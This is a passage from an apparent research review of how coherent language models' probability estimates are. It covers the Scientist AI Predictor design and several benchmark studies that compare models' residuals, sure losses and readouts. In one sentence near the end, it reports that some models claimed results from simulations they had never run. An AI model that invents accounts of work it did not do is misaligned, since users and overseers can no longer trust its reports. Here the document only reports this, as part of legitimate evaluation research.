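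One can also make a model's credences coherent without training, by replacing them with the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of wordings.

The fall is consistent with the guarantee that the right coherent credences are more accurate in every possible case, because that guarantee concerns squared error. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in the other. Averaging gives 0.35 in both. The total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.845, but the model had one answer on the right side of 0.5 and now has none.

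### The Scientist AI Predictor

Another approach is to change what the system learns to predict instead of adding a penalty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component of a planned system called Scientist AI. This component, the Predictor, is meant to forecast events without having goals of its own. The design is mainly intended for safety, but it also addresses the problem of the two authors.

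It does so by rewriting the training data. A document by the formal author becomes a record that a certain person asserted a claim, with details such as the source and date. The claim itself is a separate, latent statement, whose truth the data do not settle directly. The Predictor has to estimate how well the claim's being true would explain what people wrote. In the example, if nothing else favoured either author, the Predictor should give the claim a probability of 0.5, whatever the style of the question.

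The training target is a Bayesian posterior. A prior P₀ assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world, giving more probability to those with short descriptions. Conditioning on a dataset Dₙ of *n* records gives the posterior Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is 0 for a Predictor whose answers all match Pₙ and positive for any other. Since Pₙ is a single probability distribution, a Predictor that matched it exactly would give jointly coherent answers.

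This target is hard to reach for mathematical claims, because the posterior, like Smithies's ideal agent, is certain of everything that follows from the data. Bengio and colleagues do not expect the Predictor to find all these consequences, and they attribute its remaining doubt to limited computation.

The Predictor has two ways to answer. On the direct route, a neural network returns a probability at once. Bengio and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking, and warn that it may be incoherent. On the other route, a second network called the Explainer proposes latent statements that bear on the question. The Predictor judges how probable they are and how probable the answer is in each case, and then averages. With *x* for the context, *y* for the claim in question and *z* for the possible truth values of the latent statements, the averaging follows the law of total probability:

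P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over *z*

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a proof sketch as a latent statement. Suppose *y* is a conjecture, *x* is a set of axioms, and the sketch depends on one unproved lemma. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.8. It gives the conjecture a probability of 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if the lemma is false.

1. The case where the lemma is true contributes 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.
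2. The case where it is false contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
3. The conjecture gets 0.82 in total.

If the direct route gives 0.6 for the same conjecture, the Predictor is incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing whether the conjecture is true. The sketch is useful because a limited reasoner may find the lemma and the step from it to the conjecture easier to judge than the conjecture directly.

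Averaging does not guarantee coherence. With a different lemma, the same calculation might give 0.7, so the answer would depend on which sketch the Explainer proposed. All choices of latent statements give the same result only if the Predictor's probabilities are already coherent. In practice, the system also averages over a small sample, which adds some random error.

### What Bengio and colleagues have shown

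Little of this design exists yet. The table gives the status of the parts that matter for coherence.

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| Nearly certain answers where the posterior is uncertain become rare | Proved, on the assumption that training converges to the posterior |
| Training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed, with informal arguments |
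| The training objective is lowest only at the posterior | Stated as a requirement |
| A method for turning raw text into attributed records | Described only by its requirements |
| An efficient way to approximate the posterior | Left to future work |

The result about nearly certain answers follows almost directly from the convergence assumption. If the Predictor is almost certain of something and the posterior is clearly less certain, their probabilities must differ by at least a fixed amount, and the assumption makes such differences rare. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. This bound does not guarantee coherent answers, and it is useful only if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common.

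The assumption about interpretation matters most for separate questions. The formal model gives every statement its own true-or-false variable, so two wordings of one claim start out as two variables. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn that both wordings express the same claim, because an interpretation that holds across paraphrases and translations explains the data better. They recommend testing this with paraphrases in any actual system, and they say that in practice the Predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

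Experience with related systems supports that caution. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* discusses networks trained to produce approximate posterior predictions directly from a dataset, which is roughly what the direct route would do. Exact Bayesian updating requires a system's current predictions to equal the average, under its own probabilities, of the predictions it would make after seeing more data. TabPFN, one of these networks, which works on tables of data, does not quite meet this requirement. The conflict is between predictions at different times rather than between answers to different wordings, but it shows that training towards a posterior does not by itself produce coherent answers.

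Researchers can compare the two routes before a Predictor is finished. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this with current language models, which have not been trained to make the routes agree. Researchers can ask such a model for a probability directly, ask separately for the quantities that go into the average, and check whether the average matches the direct answer.

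## What tests of language models' probabilities have found

Peter Potash made this comparison for seven current models in October 2026. In *Latent Coherence*, he gives a model a few records and asks about something that depends on a fact it has to infer. In one item, a textile plant may close by the end of the year, and three sources have reported on it. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how accurate each source's earlier reports were. These facts determine the correct answers to five questions:

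| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the *Vigoum Gazette* a careful source? | 0.258 |
| Is it a careless source? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careless? | 0.374 |

By the law of total probability, the first answer must equal 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, which is 0.307. Potash asks each question in a separate call, so the model can't see its other answers. With P(X) for the direct answer and D for the average worked out from the other four, the residual is

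*r* = logit P(X) − logit D, where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If a model answered the last four questions correctly but gave the plant a 40% chance of closing, its residual would be about 0.41. Residuals are measured in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

The table gives the average absolute residual over 90 items, in log-odds, with 95% intervals.

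| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
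| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

The probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The test can't distinguish between these two models, but both had significantly smaller gaps than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

Every model's average residual was small, at most 0.055, on simple items that stated every number. In the hardest items, a claim was true only if several smaller claims were true, and words such as "usually" replaced the numbers. Average residuals on these items ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

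Longer reasoning did not seem to make the models more coherent. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer and were more coherent than Grok, GLM and Gemini, which used between 4,400 and 7,200. Since the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared different wordings of one question put to the same model. On average, the residual was neither larger nor smaller when a wording led the model to reason for longer.

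In one case, DeepSeek V4-Pro, like Schwarz's chess player, had all the information it needed but did not combine it. The prompt contained a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek correctly gave the shares of the older and newer lines as 0.54 and 0.46, and the chances for slowly charged batteries from each line as 0.791 and 0.386. These figures imply an answer of 0.605, but DeepSeek's direct answer was 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity. That share is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line.

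### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A model whose answers vary a little each time can have large residuals without any lasting conflict among its judgments. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Suppose the residuals for one item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. They average to 0, so averaging the answers to the three wordings mostly removes the conflict. Averaging would not help if all three residuals were 0.3.

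He separates the two effects as follows:

1. For each item, he computes the variance of the three residuals. The average of these variances is the noise variance, σ², and σ is the rewording noise in the table.
2. He squares each item's average residual and takes the mean of the squares.
3. He subtracts σ²/3, because an average of three noisy figures still contains a third of the noise variance. The square root of what remains is the persistent residual.

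GLM and Gemini have the same average residual and almost the same noise, but GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. This suggests that repeated questioning would help more with GLM. However, the intervals overlap and the estimates come from only 57 items, so the difference could be due to chance. The intervals for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku exclude 0, which is good evidence that some of their incoherence is persistent.

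A fixed correction would not remove the gap between a model's direct answers and the averages implied by its other answers. Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than those averages and Gemini's tend to be lower, but for most models these tendencies are small compared with the variation from item to item.

The two effects are also hard to separate because Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes both random variation and sensitivity to wording. A model that reliably gives a higher probability when the question begins "How likely is it" gives conflicting answers to the same question. A bettor could exploit the conflict just as Dragonevskiy's bettor exploits a difference between formal and informal questions, and averaging helps only users who ask the question in several ways.

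### Whole panels of questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) helped start this kind of testing by looking for logical conflicts in models' answers to questions that nobody knew the right answer to. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models break simple rules of probability in ways that resemble human judgment. Since then, models have become better at the simplest checks. In Potash's test, every model's probabilities for a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Researchers have also begun testing larger groups of questions, which can contain conflicts that small checks miss.

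Andrews and Sarkar test a whole group of probabilities at once. They give a model a share's daily returns for the past 60 trading days, measured in units of the share's recent volatility. They divide the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and ask about all 14 events that combine one, two or three of them, each in a separate session. They then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the bets with the largest sure loss per unit staked.

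In one especially incoherent case, the model gave these answers:

- 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0
- 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1
- 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever happens.

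Among 15 models, the average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By this measure, Mistral's answers were more incoherent than credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads, which have a sure loss of 0.15.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Its loss rose when they added questions about what two shares would do on the same day. This is partly automatic, since adding questions can never lower the largest sure loss, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed in how closely their questions were logically connected. The more closely connected sets had a higher loss, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days. These differences are small, but this model's usual loss is only 0.002.

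Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect and could raise the loss about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the user expressed optimism and one that gave a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the answers less coherent.

Averaging five answers to each question reduced the model's incoherence only a little, because it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Random variation therefore explains little of this model's incoherence.

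### Belief and readout

Two numbers may conflict because of how researchers obtained them rather than because of anything like a belief. Li, He and Li (2026) examined this in *Beyond Calibration* with two models. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model. The test used 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither.

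They asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question was which label applies. The table shows how far the sum of the probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" was from 1 on average. It also shows how often, out of 480 pairs, a system gave both claims less than 0.5 or both more than 0.5.

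| System and readout | Average gap | Both below 0.5 | Both above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it writes | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-token probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |

The gap in Qwen's next-token probabilities is close to 0.3, the gap for credences of 0.7 and 0.6, but the two probabilities usually add up to less than 1. When Qwen writes out its probabilities, they tend to add up to more than 1. Since the same model errs in opposite directions on the same questions, at least part of the conflict must come from how the probabilities are read from the model.

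Jev has only one readout, and random variation does not explain its gap. Li and colleagues estimate from repeated identical questions that randomness alone would produce a gap of 0.013. They also found a consistent upward bias in Jev's probabilities. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities should add up to 1. When Jev was asked about one label at a time, they added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items.

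Jev's probabilities for claims of the form "the label is either Y or Z" were about 0.043 too low on average, which almost cancels the excess for "the label is X". The two probabilities add up to 1.004 on average, so someone who compared only the averages would miss this bias. The sums for individual pairs still differed from 1 by 0.054 on average.

Li and colleagues did not test whether rewording a question would cause gaps of the same size. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average. Part of its 0.064 gap may therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than trouble with negation.

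Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain that when measured credences conflict, either the beliefs are incoherent or the measurement does not reflect them, and the conflict alone does not show which. They propose testing the measure with paraphrases. If it gives the same result for different wordings of a question and still reveals conflicts, there is better reason to attribute them to the beliefs.

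Their best-known figure fails this check. They drew 16 answers to each question from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. This confidence changed by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of the same question, so by their own rule we can't confidently attribute conflicts in this measure to the model's beliefs.

The figure concerns questions with two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second step alone, which it gave after being told the correct answer to the first. Matta and colleagues count these cases as incoherent because they think the second step must be easier. But a coherent model could give such answers out of ignorance. Suppose it wrongly believes that Smith directed the film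 and knows where Smith was born. It will be confident about the full question but may have no idea where Jones, the real director, was born. Chance also affects the result, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate of a share. The 31% therefore includes some cases due to ignorance or chance, and we can't tell how many.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) took another approach, training probes, which are small classifiers, on the internal activity of 12 open models. A probe estimates how strongly a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. The paper compares the estimates for two statements with the estimates for the conditional "Given the first, the second".

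At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent by the rules of the three-valued logic the researchers used. But the typical change needed to make a pair coherent was small: 0.015 per probability for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for definitions of words. These figures depend on the probe, and a simpler type found larger conflicts. The researchers treat the probabilities as estimates, not direct observations, of what a model believes.

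Because they tested only pairs, their results do not establish joint coherence, as the earlier example of the three claims shows.

Dies and colleagues mainly studied how well a belief survives alongside a model's other beliefs. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly. If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they took each of the other statements the model did not reject and checked whether the belief's probability stayed above a threshold when the model took that statement as given. A belief's stability is the share of those statements for which it did. They then had a simulated user challenge the model and compared how much beliefs with similar probabilities shifted. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the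 difference was statistically clear in only 11.

### Confidence near 0 and 1

Overconfidence can look like coherence, as it did in one of Dragonevskiy's models. If a model gives a confidence of 1 to a full question and to each of its steps, the answers are consistent because 1 × 1 = 1. Matta and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to state its confidence as a number, and the stated confidence was almost always close to certainty. By this measure, the model was more confident in the full question than in the second step in only 4.9% of cases.

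In another test, they added up the model's stated confidence in all the different answers it had given to one question. The total should be 1, but it was off by about 5 on average, which is possible only if the model was highly confident in many incompatible answers. Extreme confidence hides incoherence in tests where all the probabilities could be close to 1 together, but this test exposed it because only one of them could be.

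A similar problem arises when comparing models, because a probability close to 0 or 1 leaves less room for a visible gap. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to "the label is X". On these pairs, the gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's next-token probabilities, so confidence does not explain Jev's advantage. Jev's own gap did depend on confidence, averaging 0.142 when its first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.018 when that answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A test that used only easy questions would make Jev look more coherent than it is. Potash tried to avoid this by leaving out items whose correct probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

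### Separate and joint questioning

Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal compared separate and joint questioning directly in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They used questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They checked whether equivalent claims got the same probability, whether a complete set of alternatives added up to 1, and whether any claim got a higher probability than something it entails.

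When each question had its own chat, more than half of the cases failed for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single dialogue, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This is a yes-or-no test, so the high rates in separate chats could come from small conflicts.

Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect with share prices. Putting all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query almost eliminated its incoherence. Asking about an event together with its negation also made the answers more coherent, but pairing events that had looser logical connections made them less so.

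Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply elementary rules of probability but do not carry a shared set of beliefs from one chat to the next. This fits Elga and Rayo's picture of a divided mind, but subtraction could also explain it. A model that has just written 0.6 for a claim can subtract that from 1 to get 0.4 for its negation, so the agreement between the two answers is no evidence that 0.6 was a good estimate.

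Jev's average gap was the same, 0.064, whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or in a single request. Jev may answer each question without using its answers to the others, but TypeSafe has not published how Jev works.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence accumulates in one dialogue. Without written reasoning, five open models soon gave probabilities far from those Bayes' rule requires. With reasoning, the newer ones came close to the exact answers on a problem with a known formula. This does not conflict with Potash's result, because he compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone on a harder problem that could be solved only by simulation. When models could not run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had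 not run. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Calibration does not guarantee coherence. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 60% and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, even if it sometimes gives 60% to each of two incompatible answers to the same question.

The same bias sometimes causes both miscalibration and incoherence. Each of Li and colleagues' labels applies to an item one time in three on average, so Jev's average probability of 0.380 is too high as well as incoherent. But someone who studied only Jev's answers to "Which label applies?" would miss this bias, because those probabilities always add up to 1.

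A coherent system can also be useless or badly wrong. As Li and colleagues note, a system that gave 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to its negation would pass all their tests but provide no information about the items. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a coherent forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

Incoherent credences are not necessarily inaccurate, as *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* points out about credences that expose a bettor to a sure loss. If X is true, credences of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X have a total squared error of 0.05, while coherent credences of 0.5 in each have a total squared error of 0.5.

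The more coherent models in these tests also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by sure loss and by squared error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their sure loss varied by a factor of about 100.

Potash found a similar link within each model, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer. The average error was roughly two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when the residual was at most 0.1.

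Part of this link is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the average are 1 apart in log-odds, at least one must be at least 0.5 from the truth, so large residuals would tend to go with large errors even if the two answers went wrong for unrelated reasons. The residual is still useful, because anyone can compute it without knowing the right answer. A small residual is less informative, since both numbers can be wrong in the same way. Even when the residual was at most 0.1, the direct answers had average errors between 0.21 and 0.41, depending on the model.

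A large residual also does not show which number is wrong. When the residual was above 0.5, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Averaging over possible explanations, as Bengio and colleagues plan for the Scientist AI Predictor, would therefore correct mistakes in some models and add mistakes in others.
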